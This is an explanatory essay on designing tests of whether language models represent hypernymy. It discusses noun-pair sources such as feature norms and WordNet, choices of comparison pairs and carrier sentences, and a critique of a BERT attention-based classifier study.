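# Testing whether language models represent taxonomic abstraction with noun pairs

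## What taxonomic abstraction is and what a test can establish

Taxonomic abstraction is the step from a noun to a more inclusive category, such as from "raven" to "bird" or from "bird" to "animal". Linguists call the more specific noun ("raven") the hyponym, the more general noun ("bird") the hypernym, and the relation between them hypernymy. The everyday test is the phrase "is a kind of", as in "a raven is a kind of bird". Since about 2020, researchers have looked for this relation inside language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They give a model some pairs of nouns that have the relation and some that don't, and check whether the numbers the model computes while processing them differ between the two groups.

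Hypernymy has two logical properties that any real representation of it should preserve. It is asymmetric, since a raven is a kind of bird but a bird is not a kind of raven. It is also transitive, so if a raven is a kind of bird and a bird is a kind of animal, then a raven is a kind of animal. By contrast, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) point out in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* that opposites are symmetric (if "day" is the opposite of "night", "night" is the opposite of "day") and that the part-whole relation is not transitive.

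Mere association is neither asymmetric nor transitive. If a model stored only the fact that "raven" and "bird" often appear in the same texts, that fact would not determine which category includes the other or imply anything about how ravens relate to animals.

### Specificity and concreteness

The word "abstract" is ambiguous here because it has two opposites, which Bolognesi (2025) separates in *Beyond concreteness*. A word can be abstract as opposed to specific, meaning that it names a broader category, as "animal" does compared with "fish". It can also be abstract as opposed to concrete, meaning that what it refers to is less perceptible to the senses, as "beauty" is compared with "necklace". A general word can still be concrete: "animal" is much more general than "raven", yet anyone can see, hear and touch an animal. Concepts that nobody can touch can also have narrower kinds. Justice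 includes restorative justice, and religion includes Christianity, which includes Protestantism, which includes Calvinism, but these narrower kinds are no easier to touch than the broader ones.

It would be convenient if the two scales agreed anyway, and there is some reason to expect it, since a broad category such as furniture has fewer perceptible features in common than a narrow one such as tables. Bolognesi, Burgers and Caselli (2020), in *On abstraction*, checked this on 13,518 English nouns. For concreteness they used ratings that people had given on a five-point scale. For specificity they turned to WordNet, a hand-built dictionary database that links word senses by relations such as hypernymy, and computed three measures from a noun's position in it. The simplest counts the categories above the noun, adds one, and divides by 20, the depth of the deepest branch:

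specificity = (1 + number of hypernyms above the noun) / 20

All three measures correlated positively but weakly with concreteness. The rank correlations were 0.27, 0.30 and 0.36, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Even at 0.36, the figure for the simple formula, a noun's rank on one scale accounts for only about 13 per cent of the variation in rank on the other.

The exceptions include "people" and "ground", which came out as concrete but very general, and "monotheism" and "fundamentalism", which came out as fairly specific but hard to perceive. The second kind is rare, with only ten nouns in both the upper half of the specificity scale and the lower half of the concreteness scale.

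Both measures have faults. The raters saw each word without a sentence, so a word like "support" could bring to mind a wooden prop or a friend's sympathy. The specificity scores use the first sense listed in WordNet, which for "tablespoon" is an amount, so the word is classed as an abstraction. Such noise usually lowers a correlation, and the coefficients did rise when Bolognesi and colleagues analyzed physical and abstract nouns separately and left out those with more than one line of ancestry. The true correlation is probably somewhat higher than 0.36, but it would have to be much higher for one scale to substitute for the other.

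Suppose an experimenter ignores the difference. The taxonomic pairs include table–furniture, the comparison pairs include table–chair, and a classifier using the model's internal values sorts them with high accuracy. This could be because the model represents the fact that furniture includes tables, or because "furniture" is harder to picture than "chair" and the classifier registers only how perceptible the second noun is. Higher accuracy would not distinguish these explanations, because both predict it. The correlation is large enough to inflate a score but too small to make the two explanations equivalent.

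Matching the nouns for concreteness removes only part of the problem, because generality also affects the contexts in which nouns occur. Bolognesi reports studies of English and Italian text in which general nouns occurred in a wider range of contexts than specific ones, whether or not they were concrete. Language models learn from these contexts, so a model's internal values for "animal" may mark it as a general word, and a classifier could exploit that without any information about ravens. Specificity is a property of a single noun, given its place in the hierarchy, whereas hypernymy is a relation between two nouns. "Person" is about as general as "animal", but a raven is not a person, so pairs such as raven–person are among the most useful comparisons an experimenter can include.

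### What there is to measure inside a model

A simple test is to ask the model directly. In *Wordnet and Word Ladders*, Puccetti, Esuli and Bolognesi had Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, build a ladder of words from general to specific around each of the same 13,518 nouns. When they prompted it to act as an expert linguist, the order of the words on a ladder correlated reasonably well with WordNet's specificity scores, at 0.55 on average, and the ladders were better for concrete nouns than for abstract ones. The errors include a ladder for "creationism" that puts "theism" below it, as if theism were a kind of creationism.

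A model's answers alone don't show how it arrived at them. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, make the general point that a model may match human performance by quite different means, including patterns memorised from its training text. The words "ravens are birds" appear often in that text, so a model could classify ravens correctly by recalling them. To find out how a model produces its answers, researchers have to examine its computation.

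A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, that is, a list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the process as a running sum. At each layer, two components compute something from the current vectors and add the result back in:

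vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

A token's hidden state is the vector that represents it at a given layer. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model that many of these experiments use, has 32 layers, and each hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers. By the later layers, the hidden state at "raven" may contain a good deal of information about the surrounding sentence as well as about the word.

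The feed-forward component works on each token separately. Attention moves information between tokens, and it matters most for noun pairs. Each layer contains several parallel attention heads. For a given token, a head compares that token's state with the state of every token it can draw on and turns the comparisons into positive attention weights that add up to one. It then transforms those states, multiplies each by its weight, and adds the total to the token's own vector. If the weight from "birds" to "ravens" in some head is 0.3, that head multiplies the transformed state of "ravens" by 0.3 before including it in the total for "birds".

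The weight can be a misleading measure of how much one word matters to another. Ferrando and colleagues explain that the effect also depends on the size of the vector the weight multiplies, so a large weight on a small vector may change very little.

Which tokens a head can draw on depends on the kind of model. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a masked model, trained to fill in words blanked out of a sentence. Each token can draw on the words to its left and right. Llama is a left-to-right model, trained to predict the next token, and each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it.

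In the sentence "Ravens are birds", BERT's hidden state at "ravens" can reflect the presence of "birds", but Llama's cannot, because Llama processes text from left to right. In Llama, only the states at "birds" and later tokens can contain information about both nouns. Reversing the order of the nouns in a left-to-right model therefore also reverses which noun's hidden state can reflect the other.

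Researchers usually train a probe to find out what a model's hidden states contain. The probe is a small classifier that takes the hidden states as input and learns to predict a label, here whether a noun pair is taxonomic, while the model itself stays fixed. If the probe does well on pairs held out from its training, the hidden states contain information that correlates with the label.

Being able to decode information from a system does not show that the system represents it. Millière and Buckner illustrate this with the example of throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. The same caution applies to classifiers that use attention weights.

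### Four claims of rising strength

A paper that announces that a language model "represents" hypernymy could mean any of several things, and they differ a great deal in what it takes to support them. It helps to set out four:

1. Separation: taxonomic pairs and comparison pairs produce different internal values.
2. Generalisation: the difference carries over to nouns that the classifier did not meet in training.
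3. Directionality: the values show which noun is the category and which the member.
4. Use: the model draws on the relation when it produces its output.

A test needs little more than good comparison pairs to separate taxonomic pairs from other noun pairs. *Detecting Conceptual Abstraction in LLMs* (Regneri, Abdelhalim and Laue, 2024) took taxonomic pairs such as raven–animal from feature norms, which are lists of what people write down when given a noun. It compared them with unrelated-category pairs such as raven–person and sister pairs such as raven–crow. A simple classifier using only BERT's attention weights assigned sentences to the correct one of these three sets 75 per cent of the time, against about 33 per cent for guessing.

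The values clearly differ, but it is harder to say what the difference reflects, since "I like ravens and other animals" is sensible and "I like ravens and other people" is silly. Regneri and colleagues acknowledge that a critic could see this as a test for absurdity.

To show that a classifier generalises, a test has to rule out lexical memorisation, in which the classifier learns which single words go with which label and never compares the two nouns. This requires a word-disjoint split, in which no noun from the training pairs appears in the test pairs, in the singular or the plural. A random split is not enough, because "animal", for example, is the hypernym of so many nouns that it will almost certainly appear in both the training and test pairs.

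The natural way to test directionality is to swap the nouns. A probe that labels raven–bird as member and category should label bird–raven as category and member. Cao and colleagues gave credit only when a probe labeled both orders correctly, and they subtracted the score of a probe trained on random vectors. The best score for hypernymy was 0.18 out of a maximum of 1, from Llama 3.1 8B.

*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) found a different asymmetry. When the experimenters reversed the word order, the signal for hyponymy weakened but the signal for hypernymy held steady. These are the same relation read in opposite directions, so a clean representation of direction should treat them alike. Transitivity needs a separate test, because a probe could get the direction right for raven–bird and bird–animal but fail on raven–animal. Researchers have to train the probe only on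 the short steps and then test it on the longer one.

Even a high probe score cannot establish that a model uses the information the probe detects. To test for use, researchers need to change an internal value and observe what changes downstream. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) describes such an experiment on four Llama and Qwen models. The experimenters edit the hidden state of the more specific noun at every layer to replace its category with another, and count the edit as successful if the model then gives the new category a higher probability than the old one. If an edit at "raven" that swaps "bird" for "fish" makes the model favour "fish", the edited direction contributes to the model's answer.

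A change in a probe's reading after an edit shows that the experimenter can manipulate the signal, but not that the model uses it. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* also reports interventions, with strong effects on Llama 3.1 and weaker ones on smaller models, but it limits its claims to probe-level evidence and leaves the effect on generated text to future work.

Philosophers have made much the same distinction. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three conditions that Harding proposed in 2023 for saying that a pattern of activations represents something: the pattern carries information about that thing, the system uses the information to perform a task, and the pattern can misrepresent the thing. The paper objects that tying representation to a task makes the resulting claims less general. The objection has some merit here. A model might use the category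 of "raven" to complete "a raven is a kind of" but not to answer whether ravens lay eggs, so an intervention on the first task supports a claim only about that task.

The four claims do not form a strict sequence. An intervention that succeeds on a few dozen familiar nouns may provide evidence of use without evidence of generalisation to unfamiliar ones. A probe can score badly because the relation is absent or because the probe cannot detect the form in which it is represented. Cao and colleagues suspect that some earlier studies found no general pattern for hypernymy partly because of how they combined the two nouns' vectors before giving them to the probe. A low score is evidence against the form of representation that the probe could detect, but much weaker evidence against other forms.

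## Choosing the noun pairs, comparison pairs and sentences

Taxonomic pairs such as raven–bird, hammer–tool and carrot–vegetable are easy to make up, but psychologists have had poor results with word lists that experimenters made up. McRae, Seidenberg and de Sa (1997), in *On the Nature and Scope of Featural Representations of Word Meaning*, discuss two experiments on whether reading one word speeds up the recognition of another with a similar meaning. Both found little or no effect. The experimenters had picked the similar words by intuition, and their lists included duck–cow and kite–balloon. When people rated the similarity of such pairs on a scale from 1 to 9, the two lists averaged 3.6 and 4.5, compared with 6.4 for the list that McRae and colleagues used. The weak results may have been due more to the choice of words than to how people process meaning.

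A test of a language model can go wrong in the same way. If the true pairs are obscure, the model may fail because the words were rare in its training data. It may also pass for reasons that have little to do with categories if the false pairs are too far-fetched.

### Pairs that people produce themselves

Regneri and colleagues took their true pairs from the McRae norms, feature norms that the psychologist Ken McRae and three colleagues published in 2005. The norms cover 541 nouns for living and non-living things, and about 725 people contributed to them. O'Connor, Cree and McRae (2009) report in *Conceptual Hierarchies in a Flat Attractor Network* that thirty people listed features for each noun, and the researchers kept those listed by at least five people. That left 2,526 distinct features. Most describe what a thing looks like, does or is for (a peach has a pit, a dog barks, a hammer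 is for pounding nails). The remaining 177 name a category (a violin is a musical instrument).

McRae and colleagues had used much the same method to collect an earlier set of norms for 190 nouns, which gives a better idea of the participants' task. Each participant received a form with 20 nouns and room for ten features under each noun. The researchers asked for physical properties, uses, and encyclopedic facts such as where a thing comes from. None of these is a category, but participants listed categories anyway, and 214 category features passed the five-person threshold, more than one per noun. The researchers then standardised the wording, so that "used for transport" and "people use it for transportation" counted as one feature.

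Coders also labeled each feature in the 2005 norms by its relation to the noun, and Regneri and colleagues selected every pair labeled "superordinate". The noun on the participant's form is the hyponym, and the category is the hypernym. For example, "raven" contributes two pairs, raven–bird and raven–animal.

Such pairs suit the test because they are salient and familiar. Several people thought of the category without a prompt, so a model's failure on these pairs can't be blamed on obscure examples. But people also write about the categories that come easily to mind, so success on this list is weak evidence of how a model handles nouns it has rarely seen.

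The label "superordinate" covers more than hypernymy. O'Connor and colleagues extracted 611 pairs from the norms, using only categories that people had given for more than ten nouns and accepting pairs that as few as two people had listed. "Cat" appears under animal, mammal, pet and predator. "Pet" is a role that only some cats have, whereas a hypernym should include every member of the narrower category. In *A Set of Semantic Norms for German and Italian*, Kremer and Baroni (2010) collected norms for 50 nouns from high-school students in northern Italy and gave "pet" a separate label for roles. They also objected that the McRae norms class "carnivore" as a category but "eats meat" as a behaviour, although the two convey the same information.

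A threshold of two people also lets some plain mistakes through. The list has spiders and worms under "insect", and porcupines under both "carnivore" and "herbivore". It also has gaps, with cod and sardines under "fish" and pythons under "pet", but none of them under "animal". Kremer and Baroni explain, following McRae, that people tend to list what distinguishes a thing from other things, and being an animal does little to distinguish a cod. An experimenter therefore can't treat a pair as false just because it is missing from the list.

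Another weakness is the small number of categories. The 611 pairs use only 20 different second nouns, and "animal" is the second noun in 133 pairs, more than a fifth of the total. Adding more hyponyms doesn't help much if their hypernyms are nearly always the same.

### Other places to find pairs

WordNet has far wider coverage, but it has many levels that ordinary speakers never use, such as "corvine bird", "oscine" and "passerine" between "raven" and "bird". A model that failed on raven–oscine might still represent everything that most people know about ravens. Regneri and colleagues preferred the norms to a full taxonomy for this reason. They used WordNet only for the false pairs, because people given the word "raven" don't list categories it doesn't belong to.

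Category norms reverse the task by giving people a category and asking them to name its members. Battig and Montague published the best-known set, which covers 56 categories, in 1969. Kantner and Lindsay (2014) gave the same categories, plus Canadian provinces, to psychology students at the University of Victoria in Canada. They warn that American answers may not suit Canadians for elective offices, kinds of money or units of distance, and perhaps also for birds, sports and flowers. It is unclear which country's answers a language model should match, since its training text comes from many countries.

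Category norms have the advantage of including categories whose members nobody can touch, such as elective offices and units of distance. The McRae norms contain only concrete objects, so they can't be used to test whether a model handles such categories. But "unit of distance" is a phrase, and it fits badly into a sentence built for a single noun.

In *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms*, Devereux, Tyler and colleagues (2013) published newer feature norms for 638 nouns, collected from 123 British participants, again with thirty people per noun. They left out 51 of McRae's nouns, including "chickadee" and "cougar", which are unfamiliar in Britain. They included every feature that at least two people had listed, so an experimenter can choose a stricter threshold, and they tagged the category features.

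They also tried to include at least one related noun for every noun. In the McRae norms, "dandelion" is the only flower, so an experimenter can't pair it with another flower to make a sister pair.

The answers for "turtle" show how far salience varies. Twenty-three people wrote that a turtle has a shell. Ten wrote that it is a reptile and ten that it is an animal, with four writing both, so nearly half mentioned neither category. A pair can pass the usual threshold of five even if most participants left it out. A useful further test would check whether a model separates pairs that many people produced better than pairs that only a few did.

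Specificity scores, such as those Bolognesi and colleagues computed from WordNet, are useful for choosing a false category about as general as the true one, but they don't supply the pairs.

### Which level to test

Someone who sees a raven will usually call it a bird, although "raven" is more precise and "animal" is also true. In 1976 Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues named this preferred level the basic level. *Is love an abstract concept?* summarises their explanation that a basic-level category is the most informative one under normal circumstances, because its members are much alike while neighbouring categories differ from it in ways that matter. O'Connor and colleagues cite evidence that people are generally fastest to name objects at this level and tend to choose basic-level names in picture-naming tasks.

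For household objects, the basic level is usually the noun in the norms. For example, people say "chair" more readily than "furniture". For birds, the basic level is the category name, "bird". When McRae and colleagues included some category names on their forms, people treated "bird" much as they treated "chair". Participants often said it was hard or strange to list features for category names, and many listed members instead, such as "truck" under "vehicle". These answers made up 23 per cent of the responses for "furniture" and 20 per cent for "tool", but less than 1 per cent for "bird".

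A step up the hierarchy can therefore mean different things. Chair–furniture goes from the basic level to a broader one, raven–bird goes from a narrower level to the basic one, and raven–animal skips the basic level. The McRae norms contain all three kinds of step, and an average over them could hide that a model handles one kind and fails at another.

We might expect such differences because writers use the words differently. A writer who has just mentioned a raven can call it "the bird" in the next sentence, so the two nouns appear in similar contexts. Writers can use broader words this way too, as when someone gets into a car and then backs "the vehicle" out of the driveway. But O'Connor and colleagues note that people also use broad words for groups of things, as in having "some fruit" for breakfast. "Furniture" probably substitutes for "chair" less often than "bird" does for "raven".

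The basic level also varies between people. Ethnobiologists who studied traditional societies found that the most natural level for classifying living things was the genus, which is closer to "raven" than to "bird". A language model learns from text by both birdwatchers and people who know little about birds, so we can't know in advance which level it will treat as basic.

The safest course is to test pairs like raven–bird, raven–animal and chair–furniture, and to report each kind separately. If there is room for only one kind, pairs like chair–furniture are probably the best choice, because they start from the nouns people use most and their two nouns are less interchangeable than "raven" and "bird".

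### Building false pairs from WordNet

Regneri and colleagues generated their comparison pairs automatically. In WordNet, words with the same sense form a set, called a synset, and two synsets with the same parent, the broader synset directly above them, are sisters. For raven–animal the procedure runs as follows:

1. Look up the senses of "raven" and "animal" and keep a combination in which the "animal" sense lies somewhere above the "raven" sense.
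2. Find the sisters of "animal" and discard any that also include ravens. "Animal" and "person" are sisters, since both come directly under "organism".
3. Take the most frequent word among those that remain, which gives the unrelated-category pair raven–person.
4. Find the sisters of "raven" itself and again take the most frequent word, which gives the sister pair raven–crow.

The first step uses one noun in a pair to settle the sense of the other. For example, "bat" must mean the flying mammal when paired with "animal" and the wooden club when paired with "weapon". This step should also remove mistakes such as spider–insect, because WordNet classes spiders as arachnids.

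Choosing the most frequent word keeps rare words out, but it doesn't match the false noun to the true one in frequency. For example, "person" may be much more common than "animal". Unless the experimenter counts senses separately, they can also select a common word in an uncommon sense.

The automatic method also produced some pairs that are false in WordNet but true in ordinary speech. Regneri and colleagues give spatula–tool and barn–shelter as examples. They left such pairs in and don't count how many there are. O'Connor's list suggests that tools and utensils are especially hard to separate, since seven of its 22 utensils, among them "corkscrew" and "ladle", also appear under "tool". "Spatula" appears only under "utensil", so looking it up in the norms would not have exposed the bad pair. The better remedy is to ask a few people whether each false sentence is really false.

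Even the standard sister pair, ravens and crows, is open to doubt. Ravens belong to the same genus as crows, and "ravens and other crows" would seem normal in a book about birds. Regneri and colleagues consider "I like ravens and other crows" about as wrong as "I like ravens and other people". Many readers would disagree, and the paper reports no ratings that could settle this.

Mislabelled items like these probably lowered the classifier's accuracy, because they make the true and false sets more alike. But the procedure could also have raised accuracy. All pairs that end in "animal" have the same candidate sisters, so nearly all of them should receive "person" as the false category. A classifier could then sort these pairs by distinguishing "animal" from "person", without using the first noun. The procedure also produces raven–crow from both raven–bird and raven–animal, so the sister set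 would contain identical sentences unless the experimenters removed the duplicates.

How absurd a false pair sounds also depends on the level of the true one. For raven–bird, the procedure searches the other vertebrates and might return raven–mammal or raven–reptile. A child could mistakenly say "I like ravens and other mammals", which is less absurd than "I like ravens and other people", a false counterpart for raven–animal. There is therefore more reason to suspect that the test detects absurdity when pairs end in "animal" than when they end in "bird". An experimenter could check this by having people rate how odd the false sentences sound and seeing whether accuracy is lower for the less odd ones.

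### What each comparison controls

Regneri and colleagues wanted unrelated-category pairs to match the true pairs in generality and sister pairs to match them in similarity. The two kinds of pair complement each other but leave gaps, some of which three further comparisons can fill.

A reversed pair, such as animal–raven, contains the same words as the true pair, raven–animal, so any difference in the model's values must come from word order. A test of directionality needs reversed pairs anyway.

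A thematic associate, such as "nest" for "raven", is a noun that belongs to the same scene as the hyponym but isn't a category for it. McRae and colleagues distinguish words that are similar in meaning, such as "raven" and "crow", from words that are merely associated, such as "raven" and "nest". They report the widely accepted view that association comes from words occurring together in speech and text. A sister pair wouldn't show whether a model had merely stored such an association.

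The feature norms contain thematic associates. The people who wrote that a hammer is a tool also wrote that it is for pounding nails, so hammer–nail can serve as a comparison for hammer–tool. The norms also record how many people listed each feature, so an experimenter can pick an associate listed about as often as the category.

The last addition is to use each category noun in both true and false pairs. Raven–bird and salmon–fish are true, and swapping the second nouns gives raven–fish and salmon–bird, which are false. Each of the four nouns occurs in one true pair and one false pair, so no single word predicts the label. O'Connor's list has 39 birds and 11 fish, enough for eleven such sets without using any bird or fish twice. The nouns in the true pairs are still more similar to each other than those in the false pairs, since ravens have more in common with birds in general than with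 fish.

For each comparison, the table shows what stays the same as in the true pair ("fixed") and what can vary ("free"). The true pair is raven–animal except in the last row, where it is raven–bird.

| Comparison pair | Similarity of the two nouns | Generality of second noun | Frequency of second noun | Concreteness of second noun | Plausibility in an "is a" sentence | Identity of second noun |
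|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated category: raven–person | Free, usually lower | Roughly fixed | Free, rare words avoided | Free | Free, lower | Free |
| Sister: raven–crow | Roughly fixed | Free, lower | Free, rare words avoided | Free, often higher | Free, usually lower | Free |
| Reversed: animal–raven | Fixed | Free, lower | Free, but same two words | Free, but same two words | Depends on the sentence | Free, but same two words |
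| Thematic associate: raven–nest | Free, but association can be matched | Free | Can be matched | Can be matched | Free, lower | Free |
| Shared category noun: salmon–bird | Free, lower | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Free, lower | Fixed |

The "roughly fixed" entry in the sister row is questionable, because two nouns with the same parent in WordNet may be close, like "sofa" and "couch", or fairly remote. The duck–cow case shows how easily an experimenter can overestimate similarity. Human ratings or a measure of how similarly the words are used in text would be better evidence than their position in WordNet.

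When the sentence states that one thing is a kind of another, no set of comparison pairs can control for plausibility, because a false statement about familiar things is nearly always less plausible than a true one. To separate plausibility from the taxonomic relation, the experimenter has to change the sentence.

### The sentences around the pair

Regneri and colleagues put every pair into five carrier sentences. With raven–animal they read:

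1. Ravens are animals.
2. That raven is an animal.
3. I like ravens and other animals.
4. The raven, which was the largest animal among them, stood out.
5. I like ravens, particularly because they are animals.

Some of the wording comes from patterns that the computational linguist Marti Hearst used in 1992 to extract taxonomic pairs automatically from large collections of text. In "ravens and other animals", for example, the word "other" implies that ravens are animals. Each set contained 3,425 sentences, with five versions for each of 685 pairs. The number of pairs is a better measure of the experiment's size, because the five sentences about a pair are not independent observations.

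The frames differ in the distance between the nouns as well as in simplicity. One word separates the nouns in the first sentence and four in the last two, so an attention weight between them may change with distance alone. The fifth sentence is odd even when it is true, since few people like ravens because they are animals. A comparison between true and false pairs should therefore use only one frame, or use every frame equally often for both kinds of pair.

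#### "Is a" wording or neutral wording

All five sentences express or imply the taxonomic relation, which should make the model more likely to process the nouns as member and category. But every false pair produces a false or silly sentence, so the test may only detect absurdity.

A neutral sentence makes no claim about how its two nouns are related. For example, "The next two words on the list were raven and animal" is just as acceptable with "person" or "crow" in place of "animal". If taxonomic pairs still produce distinctive values in neutral sentences, the reason can't be that the comparison sentences are false. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because nothing in a neutral sentence requires the model to work out the relation, so it might not do so even if it has the information.

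In other sentence frames, the taxonomic pair produces the less plausible sentence. "Ravens and crows sat on the fence" is ordinary, while "Ravens and animals sat on the fence" is odd because ravens are animals. These frames can test whether a classifier trained on "is a" sentences has only learned to recognise sensible sentences. If it has, it should start to mistake sister pairs, such as ravens and crows, for taxonomic ones when applied to the fence sentences. Negation offers a similar check, because "A raven is not a person" is true and "A raven is not an animal" is false, but it works only if the model handles "not" properly.

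#### Singular or plural

Three of the five sentences use plurals and two use singulars. The choice matters partly because BERT completes such sentences differently in the singular and the plural, and partly because some nouns lack one of the two forms. "Furniture" and "clothing", which together account for 54 of the 611 pairs on O'Connor's list, have no normal plural, so a template that adds an "s" produces "Chairs are furnitures". Some of the hyponyms, such as "trousers" and "jeans", have no normal singular and don't fit "That ___ is a ___". If these errors affect true and false pairs unequally, a classifier can use them to tell the pairs apart, so someone has to read the finished sentences.

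Singular and plural sentences also differ in meaning. "That cat is a pet" describes one cat and can be true even if most cats are strays, whereas "Cats are pets" is a claim about cats in general. Roles such as pet and predator are therefore easier to accept in the singular, while a taxonomic pair such as raven–bird holds in both forms.

#### Nouns in several pieces

When a tokeniser splits a noun into several tokens, it is unclear which token stands for the noun. BERT's tokeniser split some of the plurals, so Regneri and colleagues discarded every sentence in which it had split either noun. They note that there are several methods for recombining the tokens, but that none suits every purpose.

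Discarding nouns that split into several tokens is simple, but it changes the sample. Tokenisers tend to keep common words whole, so the remaining nouns are likely to be more common than the original set. The plural frames probably lose more pairs than the singular ones. Discarding can also break up matched sentences: if "crows" splits and "animals" does not, the true sentence stays in the data while the sentence matched to it is dropped. It is better to remove the whole group of matched sentences whenever any noun in it splits, or to keep them all and use the state at each noun's last token. The last token is a natural choice in a left-to-right model because the model has not processed the whole word before then.

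#### Nouns with several senses

The people who filled in the norms often had help with ambiguous words. The lists distinguish "bat (animal)" from "bat (baseball)" and "mink" from "mink (coat)", and Devereux and colleagues added a hint in brackets wherever a word was ambiguous. The carrier sentences have no such hints. In "That bat is an animal", the last word shows which sense is meant, but a left-to-right model computes its state at "bat" before reaching it. In a false pair such as bat–person, nothing in the sentence shows which sense is meant.

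True pairs with ambiguous nouns therefore contain a clue that false pairs lack, and a classifier might respond to it. The simplest solution is to leave such nouns out. An experimenter who needs them can put the context first, as in "At the zoo, that bat...", as long as every condition has the same opening words.

### One noun in every condition

"Raven" can go through the whole design. The table uses two of the five frames, since the contrast between them turns out to matter.

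| Condition | Pair | Second frame | Third frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomic | raven–animal | That raven is an animal. | I like ravens and other animals. |
| Unrelated category | raven–person | That raven is a person. | I like ravens and other people. |
| Sister | raven–crow | That raven is a crow. | I like ravens and other crows. |
| Reversed | animal–raven | That animal is a raven. | I like animals and other ravens. |
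| Thematic associate | raven–nest | That raven is a nest. | I like ravens and other nests. |
| Shared category noun | raven–fish | That raven is a fish. | I like ravens and other fish. |

When the nouns are reversed, "I like animals and other ravens" is nonsense, but "That animal is a raven" is sensible, and so is the fourth frame, "The animal, which was the largest raven among them, stood out". These singular sentences are plausible even though their nouns are in the wrong order for hypernymy. A classifier that detects only plausibility should group "That animal is a raven" with the true pairs, while one that detects which noun is the category should keep them apart.

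"That raven is a crow" is the weakest item because bird books place ravens in the crow family, so the sentence could be considered true. An experimenter might prefer "sparrow", although sparrows are less similar to ravens. Because raven–fish is a false pair, the true pairs need to include salmon–fish, so that the word "fish" alone doesn't predict that a pair is false.

This one hyponym yields 30 sentences with all five frames, and a neutral frame brings the total to 36. These sentences share so many words that the experimenter should keep them together when dividing the data for training and testing.

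## Measuring attention between the two nouns

The experiment Regneri and colleagues published in May 2024 is a good place to start because it relies on one easily understood quantity, the attention weight between the two nouns. The model they used, BERT, was already old by then, and Llama 3.1 8B has more than twenty times as many parameters as even the larger version of BERT.

### From a sentence to 144 numbers

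Regneri and colleagues used only what they call the forward-looking attention between the two nouns. The hyponym comes first in all five carrier sentences, so in "I like ravens and other animals" this is most naturally read as the weight from "ravens" to "animals", which determines how much a head draws on "animals" when it updates "ravens". They took this weight from each of twelve heads in each of twelve layers, giving 144 numbers per sentence. They ignored the weights from "animals" back to "ravens" and all weights involving other words.

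These numbers are not available for Llama, because it is a left-to-right model. Anyone repeating the experiment on Llama would have to use the attention weight from "animals" back to "ravens", which is a different measurement.

It is also unclear which BERT model the experimenters used. The paper names BERT-large, but Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, give that model 24 layers of 16 heads, which would produce 384 numbers. The smaller BERT-base has twelve layers of twelve heads. The experimenters most likely used BERT-base and named the wrong model, though they may have used only part of BERT-large. The discrepancy doesn't invalidate the results, but anyone trying to reproduce them would have to guess which model to use.

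Each set started with 3,425 sentences (685 pairs in five frames). The experimenters dropped those with split nouns and don't report how many remained.

To sort the sentences, they used logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers there is. It multiplies each of the 144 weights by a coefficient that it learns in training, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability:

score = b + c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + c₁₄₄a₁₄₄

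probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Here a₁ to a₁₄₄ are the attention weights, c₁ to c₁₄₄ are the coefficients, and b is a constant. With three sets, the classifier computes a score for each and chooses the set with the highest score. Because the score is a weighted sum, the classifier can't learn that one head's weight matters only when another's is high. The paper doesn't report the coefficients, which would have given some idea of which heads separate the sets.

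### How well the classifier separated the sets

| Sets | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| True and unrelated-category pairs | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| True and sister pairs | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Unrelated-category and sister pairs | 0.85 | 0.50 |

One version of the paper gives the second figure as 88.0, an obvious typo for 0.88. All four results are far above chance, so BERT's attention weights differ between the sets.

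Regneri and colleagues also conclude that something other than similarity must distinguish the true pairs. "Raven" appears in much the same contexts as both "crow" and "bird", so a classifier that relied only on the similarity of two nouns should confuse sister pairs with true pairs, but the classifier got 84 per cent of them right.

This seems correct as far as it goes, but generality could be that other thing. "Animal" is a more general word than "crow". The three sets differ on both properties:

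| Set | Example | Similar nouns? | General second noun? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | raven–animal | Yes | Yes |
| Unrelated category | raven–person | Less so | Yes |
| Sister | raven–crow | Yes | No |

The classifier could do well on every row of the results even if the attention weights reflected only similarity and generality, with no information about whether ravens are animals. Similarity would separate the true pairs from the unrelated-category pairs, generality would separate the true pairs from the sister pairs, and both would separate the two comparison sets from each other.

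To rule this out, the experimenters would have needed false pairs whose nouns are similar and whose second noun is general. Whale–fish and spider–insect are good examples. Whales have a lot in common with fish, and "fish" is a general word, but a whale is not a fish. If the classifier put such pairs with the true ones, it would be responding to the two properties rather than to the relation. (It might also be responding to a popular mistake in the training text, so the experimenter would want some pairs that few people get wrong.)

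Discarding sentences may also have raised the classifier's accuracy. If BERT's tokeniser split plurals such as "crows" more often than "animals" or "people", the sister set would have ended up with a larger share of singular sentences, and so with a different mix of distances between the nouns. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, found that average attention in three left-to-right models was 38 to 52 per cent lower to a token ten places back than to one five places back. BERT may behave differently, but if distance has any such effect in it, the classifier could have gained a little accuracy by recognising the frame. Discarding more sentences from one set than another would also change the guessing rate of 0.33, which assumes sets of equal size.

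### Sensible and absurd sentences

A more serious objection, which Regneri and colleagues raise themselves, is that the classifier may only separate sensible sentences from absurd ones.

Because of how BERT was trained, we should expect it to process a word that doesn't fit its sentence differently from one that does. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT to predict missing words, but they did not always leave a gap where the word had been. They selected 15 per cent of the tokens for prediction, replaced a tenth of those with random tokens, and trained the model to predict the originals. About 1.5 per cent of the tokens in BERT's training text were therefore random substitutes. In "I like ravens and other people", the word "people" looks rather like one of these substitutes.

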